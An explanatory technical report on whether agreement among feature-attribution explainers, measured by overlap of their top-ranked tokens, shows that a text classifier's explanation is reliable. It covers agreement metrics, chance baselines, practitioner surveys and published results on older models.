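# Agreement Between Explainers as a Reliability Check: What Overlapping Top Tokens Do and Do Not Show

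## What is the overlap check and why do people use it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review positive or negative, or file a medical abstract under a branch of medicine. Most text classifiers today are neural networks built on a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, runs these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each class without an explanation.

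An explainer, also called a feature attribution method, takes a trained model and one prediction, and scores each input token by its importance to that prediction. There are many explainers, which work in different ways and often give different answers about the same text, making it hard to act on any one answer. The overlap check is a common way to deal with this. The user runs several explainers on the same prediction and compares the tokens that each one ranks highest. They trust the tokens that the explainers share, and treat the explanation as doubtful if there are few.

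### How the explainers work

Suppose a classifier labels this invented review positive with probability 0.93: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb ." The review has ten tokens, counting the full stop.

Occlusion is the easiest explainer to describe. It hides one token at a time behind a neutral placeholder and records how far the probability falls. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, write the score of token i as

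$$A_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\text{mask}_i})$$

where the first term is the model's probability for class c on the whole text and the second is the probability with token i hidden. If hiding "superb" takes the probability from 0.93 down to 0.41, "superb" scores 0.52. Some authors delete the token instead of hiding it and call the method leave-one-out.

LIME also removes words, but many at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many copies of the text, each missing a random selection of words, and record the classifier's probability for each copy. They then fit a small linear model that predicts those probabilities from the words present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The linear model registers only whether a word occurs, so the two occurrences of "is" in the review share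 one score.

SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the review to the classifier one token at a time. Each token shifts the output when it arrives, and the size of the shift depends on what is already there. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score a token by its average effect over all possible orders of arrival. For a text of M tokens that is

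$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every set of tokens without i, and f(S) is the output to expect when only the tokens in S are known. The scores add up to the gap between the output for this text and the model's average output. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but a 200-token text has far too many, so practical versions estimate. Kernel SHAP does it with a LIME-style linear fit, using a particular set of weights that makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values. For ten tokens, those weights count a copy with one token left as heavily as a copy with one token missing, and 70 times as heavily as a copy with five missing.

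The plain gradient needs no damaged copies. Calculus gives the rate at which the class score changes as a token's embedding moves slightly, and the size of that rate is the token's importance. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, number by number, and adds up the products:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

Here d is the length of the embedding and y_c is the model's score for class c. The result keeps its sign, so a token can count for or against the class.

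A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the text. It can be close to zero for a token that matters a great deal, if the model is already so sure of the class that small changes make no difference. Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by starting from a blank baseline x′ (for text, an embedding of all zeros will do), moving in a straight line to the real input x and accumulating the gradients on the way:

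$$IG_i = \left[\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt\right] \times (x_i - x'_i)$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the i-th number in the input, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the attributions to each number in its embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

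Attention-based scores come from inside the model. Attention is a component that computes a weight for each token, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes the tokens' representations in those proportions. Reading the weights as importance scores takes almost no extra computation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token in every layer has its own set of weights, so researchers have to choose how to combine them. Attention rollout, used in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), traces the weights through the layers down to the input. Attention × Gradient multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight.

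These methods fall into three families by mechanism. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP are perturbation explainers, which alter the input and observe how the output changes. The plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are gradient explainers, and raw attention, rollout and Attention × Gradient are attention explainers. The families overlap, since Attention × Gradient also uses gradients. The name "SHAP" alone does not identify a family, because Neely and colleagues also test Grad-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values using Integrated Gradients.

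### Faithful and plausible

People usually separate two properties when they ask whether these explanations are right. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and added to a classifier. Its output will sound like a person's reasons, but there is no guarantee that it has anything to do with the classifier.

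An explanation can also seem absurd and still describe the classifier accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, and LIME attributed a prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Those words have nothing to do with the difference between Christians and atheists, but a user needed to know that the classifier was relying on them.

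Researchers can judge an explanation's plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody can look up the model's true reasons and compare. They therefore rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem". The overlap check is appealing largely because it needs only a second explainer, without requiring the model's true reasons, human annotators or retraining.

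### The procedure

The check has six steps:

1. Fix one trained model and one prediction.
2. Run two or more explainers on that prediction, ideally from different families.
3. Rank the tokens under each explainer by absolute score.
4. Cut each ranking at some number k, which leaves each explainer's top-k set.
5. Intersect the sets. The share of tokens they have in common is the overlap.
6. If the overlap is high, trust the shared tokens as the ones that mattered. If it is low, flag the explanation as unreliable.

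The check ranks tokens by absolute score, so a token can enter the set because it counts against the predicted class, as "thin" presumably does in a positive review. It compares rankings instead of the scores themselves because the scores have different units. An occlusion score is a change in probability, a gradient is a rate of change, and there is no fixed way to convert one to the other.

With k = 3, suppose the film review gives this:

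| Explainer | Top three tokens |
|---|---|
| LIME | "superb", "but", "thin" |
| Integrated Gradients | "superb", "acting", the full stop |
| Occlusion | "superb", "but", "acting" |

All three sets contain "superb", so it passes the check. Occlusion shares two of its three tokens with each of the other explainers, while LIME and Integrated Gradients share only one with each other. Whether this counts as high or low overlap depends on the formula and the threshold, which the six steps don't specify. "Thin" and the full stop each appear in only one set, so a strict intersection drops both. A reader would guess that "thin" affected the model and that the full stop is noise, but the check can't distinguish them.

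Two other comparisons look similar but measure something else. One holds the explainer fixed and changes the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight copies of a classifier from different random starting points and measured how much their attention weights differed. The copies may have learned to rely on different words, so their explanations can differ even if the explainer is reliable.

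The other comparison runs one explainer more than once on the same prediction. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw their damaged copies at random, so a second run can produce a different ranking. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's output. Agreement between runs shows that the user drew enough samples, but a badly biased explainer can give the same ranking every time. Repeatability still matters to the overlap check because an unstable LIME will disagree with occlusion purely by chance. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 damaged copies per text for LIME and SHAP to reduce this variation.

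### Where the idea comes from

In research on language, judging an explainer by its agreement with others goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Papers at the time routinely presented attention weights as showing what a model relied on. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other measures of importance, so they compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text token by token. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

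The correlations were modest. Attention and gradients had an average correlation of 0.37 on IMDB film reviews, and of 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. In a much simpler model that averages its word embeddings, the film-review correlation was higher, at about 0.65. On every dataset but one, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. The argument rests mainly on this last comparison, because gradients and leave-one-out agreed better despite having different mechanisms.

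Jain and Wallace claimed only that poor correlation with several measures, such as gradients and leave-one-out, "ought to give pause to practitioners". They did not want anyone to treat those measures as "ground truth". They also conceded that unimportant tokens, whose order is close to arbitrary, might be lowering the correlation, and that agreement could still be strong among the top-k tokens alone. The overlap check compares only those top tokens. It also treats all the explainers alike, using each to check the others.

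The paper started a long argument. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed its second half, on swapping attention weights without changing the prediction, but found the correlation experiments convincing. Others adopted the correlation method. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues named it "agreement as evaluation" and listed papers that had used better agreement with established explainers as evidence that a new attention method was more faithful. But they objected to the practice, asking why any one explainer should be the standard for the others.

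Still, the intuition behind the practice is a good one, and older than machine learning: a result that several people reach by different means is likelier to be right. The review can put numbers on it. Suppose that exactly three of the ten tokens drove the prediction, and that each explainer's top three contains two of them on average. A token that one explainer picks is then a true driver with probability 2/3. An explainer picks any given driver with probability 2/3 and any given non-driver with probability 1/7, so if two explainers err independently, a token that both pick is a driver with probability

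$$\frac{0.3 \times (2/3)^2}{0.3 \times (2/3)^2 + 0.7 \times (1/7)^2} \approx 0.90$$

With three explainers, the probability that a shared token is correct is about 0.98. So mediocre explainers could yield a very trustworthy shared token if their errors are independent. If the other explainers only repeat the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 2/3 no matter how many the user adds.

Researchers currently use this approach. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues apply it to medical abstracts with five explainers and k = 20. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), an interface for tabular data, offers a looser version. It shows two kinds of SHAP and LIME side by side, along with rules extracted from the model, and users look for agreement and conflict by eye.

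### What practitioners do

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The team first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers in their work at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see explainers disagree. Drafts of the paper differ, and these counts come from the version published in 2024.

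The interviewees' idea of disagreement is close to the one in the overlap check. They typically look at the top five to ten features (such as the columns of a table or the words of a text), and 21 of the 25 called this set "the most critical piece of information" they rely on. They count different top sets as disagreement, and one participant said, "The explanations should agree on what are the most important features". Many also cared about the order within the set (18) and about whether a feature counts for or against the prediction (19), but a plain overlap measures neither. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, and 24 said that scores from different explainers are not comparable.

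In a separate user study, Krishna and colleagues examined what people do when explanations disagree. They showed 25 participants, 12 of whom had also given interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

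The study then asked participants about their own work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 said they run into disagreement between explainers. Seven of the 14 settle it with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no clear way of settling it, and two turn to some other measure, such as a test of fidelity. The paper's conclusion combines the first two groups and reports that 86% of respondents, which is 12 people, use ad hoc heuristics or are uncertain.

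These numbers are decent evidence that practitioners compare explainers and are bothered when they conflict. They are weaker evidence that practitioners trust what the explainers agree on. The answers concern what people do after a disagreement, and only a few come close to keeping what the explainers share, such as the answer from a participant who would "combine both" and noted two features that counted in the same direction. The evidence is also mostly about tabular data, since 16 of the 19 participants used explainers on tables and six used them on text.

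## How is overlap measured, and how much arises by chance?

The overlap check needs a formula that turns shared tokens into a score, and a threshold for counting that score as high. Researchers use at least half a dozen formulas, and the same two explanations can look similar under one and very different under another. Setting the threshold is harder, because two explainers that picked tokens at random would still share some, and how many depends on k and the length of the text.

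### Counting the shared tokens

Krishna and colleagues turned what their interviewees told them into a set of formulas. The simplest, feature agreement, divides the number of shared tokens by k:

$$F = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

Here A and B are the top-k sets of two explainers. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the count of all tokens that either explainer picked:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

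In the film review, LIME and occlusion share "superb" and "but", so their feature agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. Their two sets contain four different tokens in total, so their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.50. LIME and Integrated Gradients share only "superb", so their feature agreement is 0.33 and their Jaccard index is 0.20. As long as both sets contain k tokens, the two measures rank pairs of explainers in the same order, because J = F/(2 − F). But a threshold set for one measure can't be used for the other, because explainers that share half their tokens have a feature agreement of 0.50 and a Jaccard index of 0.33.

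Both formulas compare two explainers at a time. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposes agreement@k, which works for any number of explainers. A token's relevance is the fraction of explainers that picked it, and agreement@k is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one explainer picked. In the film review, "superb" has a relevance of 1, "but" and "acting" have 2/3 each, and "thin" and the full stop have 1/3 each, so the average is 0.60. The average leaves out tokens that no explainer picked, because otherwise explainers would score well just for agreeing that most of the text doesn't matter.

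With two explainers, a token that both picked has relevance 1 and a token that only one picked has relevance 1/2. So

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{|A \cap B| + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|A \cup B| - |A \cap B|\right)}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{1 + J}{2}$$

The conversion holds in the usual case of equal k and also when the two sets differ in size. Two explainers with no token in common therefore have an agreement@k of 0.5, the minimum for a pair. Readers used to scores that start at zero may misread this scale, and Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, note that people sometimes treat 0.5 as a natural midpoint for agreement between explainers.

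### Order and direction

None of these measures depends on the order of tokens within the top-k set. Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement does, because it counts a shared token only if both explainers give it the same position. This is very strict. Suppose one explainer's top four tokens are a, b, c, d and another's are x, a, b, c. They share three tokens in the same order, but their rank agreement is zero because x pushes each shared token down one place.

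Rank-biased overlap is more forgiving. It comes from research on search engines, and Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the definition

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where A_d is the fraction of tokens that the two rankings share in their first d places. The parameter p, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the first few places, and a p close to 1 spreads it far down the ranking.

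Suppose the explainers rank their top three tokens in the film review as follows: "superb", "but", "thin" for LIME; "superb", "acting", full stop for Integrated Gradients; and "superb", "but", "acting" for occlusion. Occlusion shares two tokens with each of the others, so feature agreement is 0.67 for both pairs. But occlusion and LIME agree on the first two places, while occlusion and Integrated Gradients agree only on the first. Rank-biased overlap is therefore higher for occlusion and LIME (0.95) than for occlusion and Integrated Gradients (0.81). These values use p = 0.5, with the sum cut off at the third place and rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

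Tied scores complicate any measure that uses ranks. Search programs often order tied documents by ID number, and Corsi and Urbano found that this inflates rank-biased overlap, because tied documents then come in the same order in both rankings. Ordering tied tokens by their position in the text would have the same effect. LIME produces such ties whenever a word occurs twice. A tie at the edge of the top-k set can also affect plain overlap. To correct for ties, Corsi and Urbano propose averaging over all possible orders of the tied items.

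The sign of a word's score matters more than its rank for understanding how the word affected the model's prediction. Two explainers could both rank "superb", "thin" and "but" as the top three tokens of a review, in that order. Suppose LIME scores them +0.40, −0.25 and −0.10, and the other explainer scores them +0.35, +0.20 and +0.12. Feature agreement, the Jaccard index and rank agreement are all at their maximum of 1, even though "thin" counts against a positive label under LIME, as a reader would expect, and in favour of it under the other explainer. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen such a conflict in practice, with bankruptcy counting towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

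Sign agreement deals with this by counting a shared token only if both explainers give it the same sign, so it would score the example at 1/3. Signed rank agreement also requires the same position. When Krishna and colleagues compared LIME with Kernel SHAP on images cut into patches, feature agreement was 0.95, sign agreement 0.92, rank agreement 0.85 and signed rank agreement 0.82. Neither signed measure works for every explainer. Attention weights are never negative, and the plain gradient has no sign when used as a measure of size, so these explainers can't show that a token counted against the class.

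Researchers discard everything below the top k because disagreement over low-scoring tokens can outweigh agreement on the important ones. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives a toy example in which two explainers score the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. The other six tokens get between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Jain and Wallace used, gives each pair of tokens equal weight. The explainers order 15 of the 21 pairs differently, so τ is −0.43, although they agree on the only token that matters.

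Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves and is 0.99 in the toy example. They also note that r was consistently higher than τ on real models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.36 corresponds to an r of 0.54, and one of their comparisons had a τ of 0.36 and an r of 0.58. In the toy example, r also depends almost entirely on "great", so the explainers could disagree completely about which token came second without r falling much.

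### How much overlap chance produces

Take a text of n tokens and two explainers that each choose k of them at random. Any given token enters the first set with probability k/n and the second with the same probability, so it enters both with probability (k/n)². Adding this up over all n tokens gives the average number that the two explainers share:

$$n\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

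If m explainers each pick k of n tokens independently and uniformly at random, the average number of tokens that all of them pick is n(k/n)^m. For two explainers, this is k²/n, and dividing by k gives the chance level of feature agreement, k/n.

With 25 tokens and k = 4, two random explainers share 16/25 = 0.64 tokens on average. The probability that they share exactly s tokens is

$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{k}{s}\binom{n-k}{k-s}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

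| Tokens shared (n = 25, k = 4) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% |
| 1 | 42.1% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | less than 0.01% |

Random explainers would share at least one token in 53% of such texts, and two or more in 11%. A single shared token is therefore almost no evidence of real agreement, while three shared tokens would be unlikely to arise by chance. Adding a third explainer helps if the user keeps only the tokens that all three pick, because the average number shared by chance then falls to 0.10. Looser rules let more chance overlap through. If a user runs five random explainers and keeps every token that at least two of them pick, 4.6 tokens will pass on average, more than a whole top-k set.

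The film review has ten tokens and k = 3, so two random explainers would share 9/10 = 0.9 tokens on average. LIME and Integrated Gradients share one, which is about what chance would produce and so is no evidence for "superb". Occlusion shares two tokens with each of the other explainers, and any one pair would do so by chance 18% of the time. All three explainers picked "superb", and three random explainers would have some token in common about 26% of the time. "Superb" may still be a good guess, but the overlap adds little to the evidence from one explainer.

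Chance overlap is most extreme for small inputs. Krishna and colleagues tested explainers on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset from their user study, with k = 5 out of seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 3/5 = 0.6. It averages 5/7 ≈ 0.71 by chance, so an explainer that ignored the model would still score fairly well on this test.

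Rank agreement has a much lower chance level. Two random rankings have the same item in a given place with probability 1/n, whatever k is, which is 0.14 for COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues reported that feature agreement on COMPAS tended to be slightly higher than rank agreement, and random rankings would also produce a gap in that direction. They also found less rank agreement on a German credit dataset with 20 features, where the chance level is 0.05, and suggested that one reason was the larger number of possible rankings.

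The main measures have widely different chance levels, even for texts of the same length. The chance levels for the signed measures below assume that each sign is random, with positive and negative equally likely.

| Measure | A token counts if | Leaves out | Chance level (n = 25, k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | both explainers pick it | order, direction | 0.16 |
| Jaccard index | both explainers pick it | order, direction | 0.10 |
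| agreement@k, two explainers | either picks it (half credit) or both do (full credit) | order, direction | 0.55 |
| Rank agreement | both give it the same place | direction, near misses in rank | 0.04 |
| Sign agreement | both pick it with the same sign | order | 0.08 |
| Signed rank agreement | both give it the same place and sign | near misses in rank | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap, full ranking, p = 1 − 1/n | both place it near the top | direction | 0.64 |

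The last row uses the version of rank-biased overlap from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reran SHAP on the same predictions and measured how much its rankings changed. With that paper's choice of p, two random rankings average 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.64 for almost any number of features. A score of 0.64 therefore indicates no more agreement than chance.

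Han and Kim propose a simple correction. Their own subject is DNA: they check whether an explainer highlights the stretch of a sequence to which a protein is known to bind. The chance level of that score varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins, purely because of the length of the stretch. They replace a raw score s, which has chance level π, with

$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction can reverse a comparison. Two explainers that share four of their top five COMPAS features have a feature agreement of 0.80, which becomes 0.30 after correction. Two explainers that share two of their top four tokens in a 25-token text have a feature agreement of only 0.50, but it becomes 0.40. A slightly negative value means no more than zero does. Han and Kim treat such values as uninformative and not as a sign that the explainer avoids the right answer.

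The formula k²/n assumes that an explainer with no information about the prediction is equally likely to pick any token, but real explainers tend to favour some tokens regardless of the prediction. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) describes this problem for models that read heart ultrasound. A random map that went through the same processing as the real ones did not score what its area alone would predict, and the size of the error differed between types of model. In Han and Kim's data, the binding sites cluster near the middle of each sequence, and allowing for position alone raised the chance level by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

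Something similar can happen in text, where explainers differ in the classes of words they tend to select. If two uninformative explainers both picked their top four tokens from the same 12 content words of a 25-token text, they would share 16/12 ≈ 1.3 tokens on average, about twice the 0.64 given by k²/n. So an overlap of k²/n gives no reason to trust the shared tokens, and a somewhat higher overlap may only reflect that both explainers tend to select the same kinds of words.

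Hwang and colleagues instead build a reference by scrambling one ranking by a controlled amount and measuring how far apart the scrambled copies are. They count reruns of SHAP as unstable if they differ by more than this. On a dataset of credit applicants, the top three features differed by more than the reference in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. The raw scores differed by more than their own reference in practically none of the comparisons, so a user who checked only the scores would have called SHAP stable. Small changes in scores can still reorder features whose scores are nearly equal.

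### What moves the score

Raising k raises overlap even if the explainers rank tokens at random, because the chance level k/n rises to 1 at k = n. For a text of 21 tokens, it is 0.05 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 10. Kamp and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement rose with k for most pairs of explainers, as expected from chance. The exception was LIME with Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that scores tokens in nested groups. The agreement between these two stood out most at small k.

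A small k makes the score coarse. With k = 3, it can take only four values, so one token changes it by a third. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tried several values of k before settling on 20 for medical abstracts. With k = 5 or 10, a few dominant terms decided the result and the Jaccard index varied more between pairs. With k = 50 or 100, function words diluted the clinical terms, although the comparison between explainers stayed much the same. Their method doesn't include a chance level, which for feature agreement on a 250-token abstract would be 0.08 at k = 20 and 0.40 at k = 100.

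No single k suits every text. In the Rashomon sentence, k = 1 gives perfect overlap. With k = 3, each explainer's set includes two tokens that barely matter, and the sets share only "great". Chance would give 9/7, or about 1.3, shared tokens on average, so the overlap is below chance even though the two explanations agree about everything important.

Chance feature agreement rises with k and falls with text length. With k = 4, it is 0.40 for a ten-token text and 0.04 for a hundred-token text, so short texts will look better explained than long ones. The texts that Kamp and colleagues used range from 5 to 113 tokens, and in a five-token text two sets of four must share at least three. When lengths vary, a baseline that uses only the average length is too low. Suppose half the texts in a dataset have ten tokens and half have 40. Chance agreement is 0.16 at the average length of 25, but the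 average chance agreement over the dataset is (0.40 + 0.10)/2 = 0.25.

The score also depends on what counts as one token. The word "is" occurs twice in the film review. If one explainer picks the first occurrence and another picks the second, they share a word but not a position. LIME always ranks the two occurrences equally, so a high-ranking "is" would take up two of the three places. Merging repeated words solves both problems, but it leaves only eight items if capitals are ignored, which raises chance feature agreement from 0.30 to 0.38.

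Language models also split rare words into pieces. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives the example of "unloading", which becomes "un" and "loading". If one explainer picks "un" and another picks "loading", they have highlighted the same word, but plain overlap counts this as a disagreement. If both explainers pick both pieces, the word counts twice.

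Finally, studies differ in how they rank tokens. The overlap check and Krishna and colleagues' formulas use absolute scores. Kamp and colleagues use signed scores, so a token that counts strongly against the predicted class, as "thin" might, doesn't enter the top-k set. Overlap figures from the two approaches are not directly comparable.

### Letting k vary

A fixed k can separate two tokens with nearly equal scores, or include tokens that hardly matter. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues instead used a dynamic k, which is based on the scores. Their method selects a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the text's average score, so each explainer gets its own k for each text.

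The test used DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had highlighted about four words per example. Dynamic k, which needs no annotation, averaged 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, near the human number. It mainly improved agreement for the two explainers that agreed least with the rest. For Gradient × Input, it raised agreement@k by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 and by 0.02 over a fixed k of 4. There was no gain over a fixed k above 5.

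The method can never select two neighbouring tokens. In "not good", at most one of the words can be a peak, even if the model relied on both. The method also finds many peaks in noise. If scores are random, a token's score is higher than both neighbours' and in the upper half with probability 7/24, so a text of 24 tokens would have about seven peaks. That is close to the averages for Integrated Gradients (7.3) and Gradient × Input (6.8). A larger k therefore isn't evidence that these explainers found a greater number of important tokens, though the match doesn't prove that their scores were noise. A larger k also raises their chance overlap.

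In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues tested for chance agreement by shuffling each explainer's scores within a text and measuring its agreement with its own shuffled copy. Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 against its shuffled copy but only 0.58 to 0.59 against the other explainers, which is worse than chance. Averaging only the positive scores made the threshold stricter for five of the six explainers, lowering their average k to between 3.3 and 3.8. The plain gradient's average k stayed at 4.6. With this change, no explainer agreed less with the others than with its shuffled copy, though for several the two scores were equal.

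### Comparing phrases

The same study also compares explainers by phrase. A program splits each text into short phrases that don't overlap, such as "the ships" or "are unloading", and a phrase counts as selected if at least one of its tokens is in the top-k set. This removes disagreements over word pieces, and over whether "the" or "ships" should carry the importance of "the ships". In tabular data, SHAP and LIME may also spread importance across redundant columns and produce unstable rankings, as Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) warn in *MCIR*.

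Measuring agreement by phrase also makes chance agreement more likely. In one 13-token example, Kamp and colleagues observe that six explainers with k = 4 picked 12 different tokens between them, yet most of them picked at least one token from the phrase "are unloading". Six random explainers would pick 11.6 different tokens on average, and each would have a 71% chance of picking at least one of the phrase's three tokens.

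Over the whole dataset, average agreement@k between pairs of explainers, with dynamic k, was 0.61 by token and 0.69 by phrase. Random baselines gave 0.54 and 0.57. Because agreement@k is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, the token result corresponds to a J of only 0.22, against 0.08 by chance, and the phrase result to 0.38, against 0.14. Han and Kim's correction for chance gives 0.15 for tokens and 0.28 for phrases, so comparing by phrase seems to nearly double the agreement beyond chance.

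Most of that advantage comes from the baselines. Kamp and colleagues calculated them for a fixed k of 4, which selects 16% of the tokens and 23% of the phrases in an average text. Dynamic k selects more, up to 30% of the tokens for Integrated Gradients. The shuffled copies are a fairer comparison because they keep each explainer's scores. Their agreement ranges from 0.56 to 0.60 by token and from 0.64 to 0.69 by phrase, with averages of about 0.58 and 0.66. The corrected agreement against these baselines is about 0.08 for tokens and 0.09 for phrases. The explainers agree slightly more than chance in both cases, and using phrases instead of tokens makes almost no difference.

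Whether a phrase is the right unit also depends on the task. Kamp and colleagues argue that it is a fair unit when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because examples with different labels seldom differ by just one word. They caution that in other tasks it can matter a great deal whether the model relied on a noun or on the word that modifies it. In a film review, for example, one explainer might highlight "superb" in "a superb film" while another highlights "film". A comparison by phrase would count them as agreeing, although only "superb" expresses an opinion.

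## How much do explainers agree on text?

In tests on text models, explainers usually agree more than they would by chance, but often only slightly more. How much they agree depends heavily on the model, and the best-known figures come from small classifiers that are several years old.

### Older classifiers

In 2021, Neely and colleagues compared explainers on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and on DistilBERT, the small transformer in Kamp and colleagues' studies. They trained both models on five datasets. IMDb contains film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. In SNLI and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, it judges whether two questions are duplicates.

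The team ran LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and an attention explainer on 500 test examples from each dataset. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input and divides the difference among the tokens. Deep-SHAP uses DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values.

Kendall's τ measured how closely two explainers agreed in ranking all the tokens in a text. Excluding attention as an explainer and pairs in which one explainer builds on the other, τ averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two explainers put 71% of token pairs in the same order at a τ of 0.43 and 55% at 0.11. Random rankings would average 50%. The two models were about equally accurate on IMDb (87% and 89%), so the lower τ doesn't indicate that DistilBERT failed to learn the task.

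Averaging the published correlations separately for each dataset gives this:

| Dataset | Input | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | one text | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | one text | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | pair | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | pair | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | pair | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Neely and colleagues reported lower agreement on pairs of texts than on single texts (0.19 versus 0.27, with attention included). The BiLSTM accounts for all of that difference. DistilBERT's explainers agree poorly on every dataset, and their highest agreement is on one of the pair datasets.

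Attention had an average τ of 0.18 with the other explainers on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other explainers slightly better than they agreed with one another. Jain and Wallace had argued against attention because they found the opposite pattern in recurrent networks. The same reasoning applied to DistilBERT would count against LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues took such results as a further reason not to grade explainers by agreement.

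A low τ can hide agreement about the top tokens, as it did in the Rashomon sentence. In a film-review sentence from Neely and colleagues' 2022 follow-up, τ averaged 0.01 across explainers, although nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically". But the low averages probably aren't due only to the use of Kendall's τ. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson's r, and Kamp and colleagues, who also used DistilBERT, found agreement only slightly above chance when they tested selected tokens.

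Krishna and colleagues measured top-k agreement on text using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that sorts items from the AG News dataset into four topics. They set k = 11, a quarter of the average item length, so two random explainers would have a feature agreement of about 0.25. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input had a feature agreement of 0.61.

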